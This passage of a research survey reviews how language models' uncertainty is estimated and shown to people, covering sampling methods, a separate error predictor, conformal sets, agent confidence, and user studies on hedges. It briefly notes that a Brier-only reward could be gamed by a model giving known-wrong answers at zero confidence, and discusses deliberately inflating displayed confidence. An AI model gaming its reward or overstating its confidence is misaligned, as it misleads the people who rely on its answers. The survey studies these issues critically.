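A second language model usually groups the answers by checking whether each of two answers implies the other. For example, "The Elbe" and "It lies on the Elbe" imply each other, so they go in the same group. The groups here hold 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of the answers and add 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 to the entropy, for a total of 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or about 2.30. If the three answers outside the largest group had all named the Oder, the entropy would be 0.61, and if each had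 named a different river it would be 0.94, but self-consistency would still be 0.7 in both cases.

The user can also ask for a stated confidence with each reply and average it over the replies with the majority answer. If that average is 0.9 and the self-consistency score is 0.7, weighting the two equally gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8.

A serious weakness of all these scores is that they measure only how stable an answer is, so they miss errors that a model repeats consistently. If a widely copied error in its training text places the town on the Elbe, a model may give that answer ten times out of ten. Self-consistency is then 1 and semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a correct answer it gave every time. The lender's formula is an extreme case, because it returns 0.27 for the refused applicant on every run. Asking a different model can expose some of these errors, but models that learned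 from the same text may repeat them.

### What a second sample adds

Hidden reasoning makes repeated answers expensive. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how the quality of uncertainty estimates changes with the number of answers. They used three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights and 17 sets of questions, most of them multiple choice. For each question they generated ten answers with stated confidences, then computed the scores on smaller random samples of those answers. The combined score is the equal-weight average from the river example. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100, so 50 is equivalent to guessing.

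| Questions | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Self-consistency, 2 samples | Self-consistency, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.3 | 81.4 | 70.6 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| Science and engineering | 73.8 | 78.3 | 66.6 | 75.5 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| Humanities | 68.5 | 72.6 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 77.0 |
| Law (part of humanities) | 57.4 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 66.8 | 65.4 | 68.1 |

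In each of the three fields, the combined score did better on average with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. Two samples give a self-consistency of 1 if they agree and 0.5 if they disagree, so most answers are tied. The stated confidence then ranks the tied answers. The exact weighting mattered very little, as long as neither signal had a weight of zero.

In mathematics, average AUROC rose from 71.3 to 84.2, about twice the gain in the other fields, but a third of that average comes from just 60 competition problems, where AUROC rose from 66.4 to 89.5. On the other two mathematics sets, with more than 1,300 problems each, the gains were 6.8 and 9.0 points, much closer to the 6.4 points in both science and humanities. A second sample seems to add six to nine points in most subjects.

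Confidence scores were consistently weak in law. A single stated confidence was only slightly better than guessing, and the combined score from eight samples still ranked a wrong answer above a correct one nearly a third of the time. Del and colleagues suggest that confidence scores work best in mathematics because developers train reasoning models most heavily on it, but they did not test this explanation. A user deciding which legal answers to check can't assume that a method with good average results will help much.

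The wording of the request also affects stated confidence. Asking the models to reflect on their certainty, rather than just give a number, lowered AUROC in mathematics from 73.2 to 69.4 but raised it in the humanities from 70.0 to 71.4. In a separate test, a model read the finished reasoning in a second pass and rated it. AUROC in mathematics ranged from 67.6 to 73.8 depending on the instructions, even though the reasoning was identical.

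The methods can rank differently on simpler tasks. When Merdjanovska and colleagues compared them on four classification datasets, self-consistency with four samples had an AUROC of 0.573, below both stated confidence (0.661) and the probability of the label (0.623). They also found that a common plotting choice can hide this sort of weakness. Methods are often compared by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers set aside. Four samples give only a few possible scores, so the curve has few real points. If these are joined with straight lines, the method gets credit for thresholds that no user could choose. Self-consistency ranked first of five methods when the points were joined with straight lines, but last when they were joined with steps, which is the correct choice here. Published rankings may therefore depend on a detail that many papers don't report.

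The broadest recent comparison, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), tested 24 methods that need only query access. It used four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, and four sets of questions, with 500 questions from each. Here too, no method was best everywhere. Methods that combine several signals did well in most conditions, which agrees with Del's result. Methods that compare candidate answers with one another also did well in most conditions.

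DiNCo, one of the methods in their comparison, does both. It collects the model's stated confidence in each candidate answer and checks whether the total exceeds 1. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to the Elbe but also 0.6 to the Oder and 0.3 to the Spree. These add up to 1.8, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers can't total more than 1, so DiNCo divides 0.9 by 1.8 to get 0.5. It then averages this with the self-consistency of 0.7 to get 0.6. (The full method also gives less weight to rival answers that overlap or don't conflict.) The correction catches a model that would be confident in almost any answer, but not one that is confident in a single wrong answer and dismisses all the others.

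### A separate model that predicts errors

The estimate can come from a different model than the one that gave the answer. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a question and a response and estimate the probability that the response is correct. They started from an open model with 8 billion weights that handles text and images, and trained it on 32,419 responses already marked right or wrong. The responses came from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and covered 20 benchmarks. Pinocchio needs no access to the answering model and makes only one pass, so it takes less compute than a second sample from a large reasoning model.

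Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.862 on new questions answered by the same seven models. On a matched set of 1,953 responses used to compare it with other methods, it scored 0.863, while the models' stated confidence scored 0.610.

The same comparison shows how calibration differs from discrimination. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the stated confidences from 0.299 to 0.034 but left their AUROC unchanged at 0.610. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE to 0.009, with an AUROC of 0.644. Pinocchio's ECE was 0.107. So the corrected stated confidences gave more accurate percentages than Pinocchio did, but were far worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

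Some of Pinocchio's advantage comes from identifying which questions are hard. The models' accuracy ranged from 17% on one benchmark to 88% on another, and Pinocchio normally receives the names of the benchmark and the answering model. Without those names, its AUROC fell to 0.813. Within individual benchmarks it averaged 0.793, but only 0.653 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hayes and colleagues also compared responses to the same question, which holds difficulty fixed, using 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others had not. The AUROC was 0.726, which shows that Pinocchio also uses the content of the answer. For someone who already knows that a question is hard and wants to know whether to believe a particular answer, 0.726 is a more realistic figure than 0.862.

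Pinocchio also worked on models it was not trained on, with an average AUROC of 0.814 across thirteen of them. Its scores ranged from 0.783 on Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after Pinocchio was trained. The mix of training models mattered a lot. A version trained on only the four strongest models averaged 0.649 on eleven unseen models, and adding three weaker models to the training set raised this to 0.814.

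The percentages transferred much less well. On four open models that Pinocchio had not seen, its ECE was 0.259 overall. Refitting the scores on about 100 marked answers reduced this to 0.058. Anyone using such a tool on a new model can therefore trust its ranking more readily than its percentages, and should mark a sample of answers from their own work before relying on a threshold such as 90%.

Hayes and colleagues also tested repeated sampling on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. On the hard benchmarks, semantic entropy and self-consistency performed close to guessing, and drawing more samples did not help. The same code worked as expected on easy questions with short answers. This fits the weakness described above, since agreement between samples is weak evidence of correctness when a model rarely finds the right answer. Del's better results came from newer reasoning models,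 so the two findings don't contradict each other.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction instead returns a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the correct one. It can start from almost any confidence score, even a badly calibrated one.

Suppose a user has 99 questions with known answers and wants the sets to contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time. For each question, the user samples ten answers and computes an error score, which is 1 minus the share of samples that gave the correct answer. The user then sorts the 99 scores from low to high and takes the 90th as a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the set for a new question includes every answer that at least 20% of the samples gave, because those answers have error scores of 0.8 or less. For the town in Germany, the set is the Elbe and the Oder.

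The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new question is of the same kind as the other 99, its error score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the correct answer is in the set. In general, with n marked questions and a tolerated error rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

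P(the correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the marked questions and the new one is equally likely. This fails if the new questions are harder than the marked ones or about a different subject. Even when it holds, the guarantee is an average over questions, so the sets could contain the correct answer 99% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones.

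Conformal prediction can reveal that a model is consistently wrong, but it can't correct the model's answers. If the correct answer never appears in the samples for ten or more of the 99 questions, each of those questions has an error score of 1, so the threshold is 1. Every possible answer then qualifies, including those the model never gave. The guarantee still holds, but the set is useless because it contains every river in Germany.

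The size of the prediction set can also be a useful signal. Lin and colleagues describe KnowNo, a 2023 method that has a robot ask for help when conformal prediction leaves too many plausible plans. But the guarantee weakens over a long task. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of producing a set that omits the correct action, the chance of at least one omission can be as high as 50% (50 × 1%). An agent's steps also depend on its earlier actions, which violates the guarantee's assumption that they are exchangeable.

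### Confidence over an agent's steps

Multiplying an agent's confidence at each step gives an estimate of its chance of success if errors at different steps are independent. Under that assumption, an agent that is right 95% of the time at each of 20 steps would complete all of them only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show how far the product of an agent's confidence at each step can be from its actual chance of success. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and both succeed if the same coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated. The product is 0.25, but the agent succeeds half the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. The confidence at each step is still calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but the agent never succeeds. Calibrated confidence at every step does not guarantee a calibrated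 estimate for the whole task.

In practice, multiplying the probabilities for each step can give an estimate that is too low or too high. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, attempted simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. Multiplying the actual success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but the agent completed all 20 without a misstep in 62% of runs. The estimate was too low because runs that were going well tended to keep going well. Multiplying stated confidences can instead give an estimate that is too high. In a separate test with chains of four mathematics or trivia questions, the models were overconfident about each answer, and the calibration error grew from 0.16–0.20 for single questions to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains.

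Another option is to ask the agent at each step how likely the whole task is to succeed. In one test, Qwen2.5-32B made these forecasts on 300 questions that required several searches. Its forecasts were 17 percentage points too low on average at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. The expected calibration error (ECE) over all the steps together was 0.125, which doesn't reveal most of this change. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (72% against 66%), but its ECE was about twice as large, at 0.248, and it was overconfident at every step.

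The drift was worse on the long household tasks. Over the last ten steps, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 42 points too high and Llama 3.1 8B's were 83 points too high. Agents that are doing well finish early, so a run still going at step 45 is probably failing, and the forecasts did not account for this. A simple formula using only the step number predicted success better than either model's forecasts. Llama's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.293, which means a higher forecast was a sign of failure. On the search questions, the comparison with the step number was less clear, and Gemini's forecasts ranked its runs better than the step number did. These are only a few models on two kinds of task, but the late overconfidence appeared in all of them.

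A user would most like a warning when the agent first goes wrong. In Qwen's household runs that included an error, the first error came about a third of the way through on average. The agent's stated confidence in the mistaken action averaged 0.86, and only 10% of these runs succeeded. Pinocchio doesn't help here, since its AUROC was 0.53, close to chance, when Hayes and colleagues used it to judge individual reasoning steps.

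Even an accurate forecast of failure isn't enough to decide what to do. Two runs may each have a 60% chance of failing, but a single question to the user might save one of them, while in the other the agent has already deleted the files it needed. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that an agent should estimate how much an intervention would help. Methods and benchmarks for this are not yet well established.

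### Training for calibrated confidence

Some of this overconfidence comes from training. Lin and colleagues cite 2022 work which found that large models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions under suitable prompts, and later evidence that tuning models on people's preferences can make calibration worse. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't encourage a model to report doubt, because a confident guess gets the same reward as a hesitant one.

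A reward can include the stated confidence. The simplest way is to subtract the Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer:

reward = y − (c − y)²

If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c². This is largest when c equals p, so a model does best by stating the true probability. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, a stated confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, 0.9 earns 0.45 and 1 earns 0.4. The first term, y, is necessary because with the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. With both terms, the expected reward for stating the true probability is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

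Earlier methods, such as R-Tuning (2024), relied on examples. R-Tuning sorts training questions by whether the model already answers them correctly, then trains it to express certainty when answering those it got right and uncertainty when answering the rest. Newer work includes uncertainty in the training of agents. According to Lin and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reward a tool-using agent when its stated confidence matches whether its tool calls succeed, which penalizes confident mistakes. Pan and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for stopping runs that would have failed and penalize it for stopping runs that would have succeeded. This directly trains the decision to stop, which may matter more for an agent than an accurate confidence percentage.

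Such training has limits. A model learns calibration on its training questions, and the transfer results for Pinocchio show how quickly percentages can go wrong on new material. Developers often train small, cheap models to imitate large ones, and a small model may learn to copy a large model's confident tone without learning to solve the same problems. Lin and colleagues found no work that tested whether an agent trained this way stays calibrated about completing whole tasks.

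## What people do when shown a system's uncertainty

The effect of a confidence score depends on how people respond to it. A loan officer who sees a 0.27 chance of repayment might accept the estimate, ignore it or ask for bank statements, and the choice can depend on how the screen displays the number.

### Numbers, words, highlights and sets

A system can show its uncertainty as a number ("70% likely to be right"), a phrase ("I'm fairly sure"), coloured highlighting or several possible answers. A phrase can be in the first person ("I'm not sure") or impersonal ("It's unclear"). The estimate can apply to the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or each word.

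Numbers are more precise than words, which sometimes matters. Suppose it takes five minutes to look up an answer, and acting on a wrong one would waste two hours. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of error is above 5/120, or about 4%, so the user should check an answer with 95% confidence as well as one with 70%. They couldn't work that out from a phrase such as "very likely." But people, even experts, often misread numbers, according to earlier research that Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) summarize in *I'm Not Sure, But*. People tend to prefer words and find them more intuitive. Researchers also disagree on how to translate between the two. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues note in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium.

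The effect of a phrase also depends on its context. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, had people play a trivia game in which they saw a question and only the opening words of a system's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They could rely on the hidden answer and gain or lose points, or choose to look it up later for no points. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants. People relied on a moderately confident phrase less if the system usually sounded certain than if it usually sounded unsure. They relied on the same phrases more when the question involved calculation. A greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by only about three percentage points.

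Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read language models' ordinary, unhedged explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's own confidence reduced this overestimation.

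### Measuring agreement, accuracy, checking and trust

Most experiments on uncertainty displays use what psychologists call the judge-advisor design. A participant sees a question and the system's answer, then gives their own answer. In a variant, the participant answers first and can revise after seeing the system's answer, which shows more directly whether it changed their mind. Kim and colleagues chose the simpler version because they didn't expect participants to know the answers.

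Agreement with the system is the usual measure of reliance, but it can't show whether the reliance was appropriate. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and the system gets a share *a* of them right. Participants accept a share *r* of its right answers and a share *w* of its wrong ones. Then

agreement = a × r + (1 − a) × w

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

If the system is right half the time, accuracy simplifies to ½ + ½(r − w), so it depends only on the difference between the share of right answers people accept (r) and the share of wrong answers they accept (w). Suppose people accept 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, which gives 80% agreement and 60% accuracy. A warning that lowers both rates by 20 percentage points reduces agreement to 60% and leaves accuracy at 60%. A warning that lowers only the acceptance of wrong answers, to 30%, also reduces agreement to 60%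 but raises accuracy to 80%.

The same warning can do harm if the system is usually right. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the first warning lowers accuracy from 84% to 68%. Many experiments use systems that are wrong half the time, so that there are enough errors to study. This makes general distrust look less harmful than it would be with a good system.

Studies need to measure trust and checking separately because people can distrust an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to AI errors and found that nearly all measured reliance, while few measured skepticism or checking directly. People's confidence is a poor substitute for these measures. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026),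 people felt less confident in their decisions when a forecast showed its uncertainty, but their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional search engine, based on replies from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023. Four answers were right and four were wrong. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but it seems..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

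| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

(The last group's "agreement" is how often they reached the system's answer without seeing it.)

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so there isn't clear evidence that the first person works better. Within the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of the plain answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a larger drop than in the first-person group, where agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%.

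The first-person group may have done better because the hedges made people more careful with every answer. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, this group still answered 43.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 32.8% for the impersonal group and 33.0% for the group that never saw hedges. These figures come from an exploratory analysis that fitted separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough.

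Random hedges could help because the system was wrong half the time and participants could look for the answer elsewhere. Participants in the first-person group reported using their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. People without the AI answers did best, and nearly all of them searched.

The results also suggest when a first-person hedge is worth adding. It reduced acceptance of right answers by 3.0 points and of wrong answers by 8.4 points. For answers that are right a share *a* of the time, the hedge therefore improves accuracy only if

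8.4 × (1 − a) > 3.0 × a

which means that *a* must be below about 74%. For the impersonal hedge, the limit is about 57%. People might react differently to a more accurate system, so these limits are only approximate. But they show why a developer shouldn't add "I'm not sure" to answers that are right 95% of the time.

Companies may worry that admitting doubt will make users trust them less. In Kim's experiment, first-person hedges did make people less willing to use the system (an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges). Impersonal hedges did not, and neither kind changed how competent and honest people thought the system was. Research on communicating uncertainty more generally gives the worry little support. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies, 23 of which showed no significant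 effect on trust, and found no effect overall.

### Marking the doubtful step or word

A single hedge on a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. If a model explains a drug's use correctly but is unsure of the dose, marking the dose as uncertain would show the user what to check.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this with 192 people, using eight medical questions like those Kim and colleagues used. GPT-4o-mini had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score. The fourth saw doubtful words shaded in red. Participants could follow links in the answer or use a search panel.

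| Uncertainty display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Word-level shading raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, a significant increase, but accuracy did not improve. People accepted about six percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers, so the two effects cancelled out (see table). Shading a few words may have made the rest of the text look reliable. The shading was based on token probabilities, so a false statement written in very predictable words could go unshaded.

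The step-level diagram left agreement almost unchanged but reduced checking. People clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without any display, and searched the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. One participant explained, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside sources. But people with the diagram accepted just as many wrong answers as people with no display, so it did not improve their judgment and may only have made the answers look thorough.

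None of the accuracy differences was significant. With 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but there is no sign of a large one. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of the display's design, because each display estimated uncertainty differently and had a different visual form. The researchers argue that using the same method for all three would have been unrealistic. That is reasonable, but a simple list of steps with scores might not have reduced checking in the same way.

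Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, found that a moderate amount of information about uncertainty best supported appropriate reliance.

### Showing several possible answers

A conformal prediction set is a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. It can show users the alternatives as well as the model's doubt. If a model is unsure whether a town lies on the Elbe or the Oder, the set can list both rivers, so the user knows what to look up.

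But it's less clear how to act on a prediction set than on a single answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a set is underdefined, because the guarantee doesn't tell a person how to choose among the answers. Suppose a doctor sees the set "flu or meningitis" for two patients. The model gives flu a probability of 0.85 and meningitis 0.10 for the first patient, and 0.50 and 0.45 for the second. The doctor might treat them differently if she could see these probabilities. Prediction sets suit people who prepare for the worst possibility, such as a very cautious doctor who would treat both patients for meningitis. Someone who has to weigh the risk of meningitis against the harm of unnecessary treatment needs the probabilities.

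*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports experimental evidence that people can use prediction sets effectively, which earlier work had mostly assumed. In one earlier test, people compared sets with single predictions, but the experimenters had picked some of the images to highlight cases where the single prediction was wrong. This made the sets look more useful than they would be on ordinary images.

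In 2023, Straitouri and colleagues proposed requiring experts to choose an answer from the set. An expert's accuracy is then

P(right answer is in the set) × P(expert chooses it, given that it is there)

Smaller sets make the choice easier but leave out the right answer more often. If large sets contain the right answer 95% of the time and the expert then chooses it 80% of the time, accuracy is 76%. With smaller sets, the two figures might be 85% and 95%, for an accuracy of about 81%. The method searches for the error rate that gives the expert the highest accuracy, which may be quite different from the usual 5% or 10%. But an expert who knows the right answer is missing can't give it.

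### What the person can add

Even when people understand a confidence score and respond to it sensibly, their decisions may not improve. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones. Their decisions were no better overall, because people also struggled with the cases in which the system had low confidence.

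The reason is easy to see with a lender's model. Suppose it has low confidence in 200 of 1,000 loan applications and gets 60% of those right. If it hands them to a loan officer who also gets 60% right, the lender gains nothing. An officer who gets 75% right would add 30 correct decisions, and one who gets 50% right would lose 20. In general, if people take over the low-confidence cases,

change in accuracy = share of cases taken over × (person's accuracy on them − system's accuracy on them)

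A loan officer who sees only the applicant's income and debt has no more information than the model and is unlikely to do better, but one who has also seen the applicant's savings might. The person needs knowledge that the system lacks and that is useful in the cases where the system is unsure. It doesn't help if the officer is excellent at spotting safe loans that the model already approves with confidence.

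Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers point out in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* that most studies use AI assistants that are more accurate than the people they advise. This gives people little chance to contribute. If the assistant is more accurate even when it is unsure, showing its uncertainty can only encourage people to overrule it when they shouldn't.

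The broader evidence fits this explanation. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together on the same task. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* and report that showing the system's confidence did not change this result. The combination did better than either alone in studies where people were more accurate than the AI system.

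People without special knowledge can still benefit from a warning if they can check the answer. Kim's participants didn't know the medical facts, but they could look them up. This may be the most common way a language model's expressed uncertainty helps users, and it depends on how easily they can check the answer. Blanchard and colleagues' review found that source citations, which make checking easier, reduced reliance on wrong answers more dependably than most other cues.

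### Doubt in the right place

A warning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often on the wrong ones. Poelitz and colleagues tested how much this matters using recordings of a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and an AI model, GPT-4.1, picks it from a collection that the person can't see. In these recordings, the model picked the right piece only 36% of the time. They showed the recordings to 210 people and asked what they would do next, such as accept the move, undo it or ask the model to verify it.

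| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Added description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, plus hedges where the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With only the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description helped because they could compare it with the instruction. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong moves helped further, and people then told right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board. But to place these hedges, the researchers had to know which moves were wrong, information a real system would not have.

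In the fourth condition, the model's own estimate of its uncertainty determined where the hedges went. People rejected many more of the right moves and only slightly more of the wrong ones than they did with the description alone. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong moves shrank from 21.5 percentage points to 10.0, though this change was not statistically significant. Of the hedges, 69% were on wrong moves, which is only slightly better than random placement because 64% of all the moves were wrong.

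Randomly placed hedges helped in Kim's experiment, but the nearly random hedges here did not. One especially relevant difference between the tasks, among several, is that doubtful participants in Kim's experiment could search for the answer, whereas these participants could only state what they would do next and never learned the result. An uninformative warning can still be useful as a reminder to check, but only if people are able to check.

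Chatbots display a general warning on every page that they "can make mistakes", which applies equally to every answer. Blanchard and colleagues report that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study, such a warning made no difference to how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail seems more promising, since in another study it helped people find errors in three kinds of task.

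### Is better-calibrated confidence always better?

If badly placed warnings mislead people, it seems developers should make displayed confidence as accurate as possible, and Fregosi and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, then saw a simulated AI system's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The system was right on half the puzzles. When its confidence was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on average. When the labels were the wrong way round, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

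People were more likely to abandon a correct answer of their own when the system was confidently wrong. But labeling correct advice as low-confidence had a larger effect. The researchers' index of how readily people rejected correct advice was 5.96 with that label and 0.53 with a high-confidence one. Stating too little confidence can therefore be as harmful as stating too much, particularly for people who need the system's help. In a pilot study, unaided participants solved only about 26% of the puzzles.

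The experiment doesn't quite test calibration, however. A calibrated system is wrong a fifth of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and each of those errors would count as miscalibrated here because confidence was high. The "calibrated" condition combines correct labels with perfect discrimination, which no real system has. Each puzzle also had the same label for every participant, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles.

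Fregosi and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) indicating that deliberately exaggerating a system's confidence can sometimes improve people's performance. This can happen if people give advice too little weight. Suppose a person's own answers are right 70% of the time and the system's are right 80% of the time, but the person moves any stated confidence halfway towards 50%. They treat an accurate 80% as 65% and keep their own answer. If the system shows 95% instead, they treat it as 72.5% and switch to the system's answer, which raises their accuracy from 70% to 80%.

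The obvious objection to exaggerating a system's confidence is that it gives people false information. Many people also use a confidence score for more than choosing between two answers. A doctor who would order another test at 80% may decide not to at 95%. And people discount advice to different degrees. Someone who takes stated confidence at face value, and whose own answers are right 85% of the time, would rightly keep their answer if they saw 80%. An exaggerated 95% would lead them to switch, lowering their accuracy to 80%.

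The benefit may also fade as people gain experience. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of advice more than stated confidence did. Users who notice that "95%" answers are wrong a fifth of the time will probably discount them more, and the developer would have to exaggerate further to get the same effect.

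So better calibration doesn't guarantee better decisions, but the case for deliberately false scores is weak outside a narrow experiment. A developer who finds that users undervalue good advice can tell them so, or show how often the system was right on earlier cases with the same score. Either approach leaves the doctor with a number she can use. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found both benefits and drawbacks in telling people about calibration, so these approaches need testing too.

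### Learning from results

People can learn how much to trust a confidence score if they find out which answers were right. But Berger and colleagues found that only 10 of the 74 studies in the meta-analysis told participants the correct answers as they went along. Participants typically completed about 30 cases in one session, without any practice. Someone who uses the same system every day for a year may respond to its confidence scores very differently.

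Berger and colleagues compared how well people and AI performed together with how well the better of the two performed alone. Together they averaged 0.17 standard deviations worse in studies without feedback and 0.12 better in studies with it. The evidence for a difference was only tentative, and none of the studies had assigned feedback at random. The pattern also appeared only in studies that gave participants explanations of the system's answers. Feedback could plausibly make confidence scores more useful, but these studies don't establish that. A direct test would show everyone the same scores and tell only half of them, chosen at random, whether each answer was right.

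## How why and why-not questions are answered

A confidence score can help people decide which answers to check, but to get an explanation they have to ask why. A full reply takes five steps: identify the fact, settle on the foil (the alternative it is compared with), find what separates the two, select a few of the causes, and put them into words. Most explanation methods concentrate on the third step, which a contrastive method can't start without a foil.

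A toy classifier shows how much depends on the foil. It scores an animal on three labels and picks the highest, counting each feature as 1 if the animal has it and 0 if not:

zebra = 2 × stripes + 2 × hooves

tiger = 2 × stripes + 2 × claws

horse = 2 × hooves

An animal with stripes and hooves but no claws gets these scores:

| Feature | Zebra | Tiger | Horse | Zebra minus tiger | Zebra minus horse |
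|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hooves | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claws (absent) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Stripes and hooves raise the classifier's zebra score equally, so an explanation of that score alone ranks them the same. But stripes raise the tiger score just as much, so only the hooves explain why the classifier answered zebra rather than tiger. Only the stripes explain why it answered zebra rather than horse.

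### Settling the foil

People often leave the foil out of the question, as Miller observed, and a system may guess the wrong one. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who asks why an employer decided to hire X. The person might mean "rather than not hire X" or "rather than hire Y". If Y has the same degree as X, citing X's degree helps to answer only the first question, and Y might wrongly conclude that the employer had overlooked hers.

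*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When someone asked him why he robbed banks, he replied, "That's where the money is." He explained why he robbed banks rather than other things, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all.

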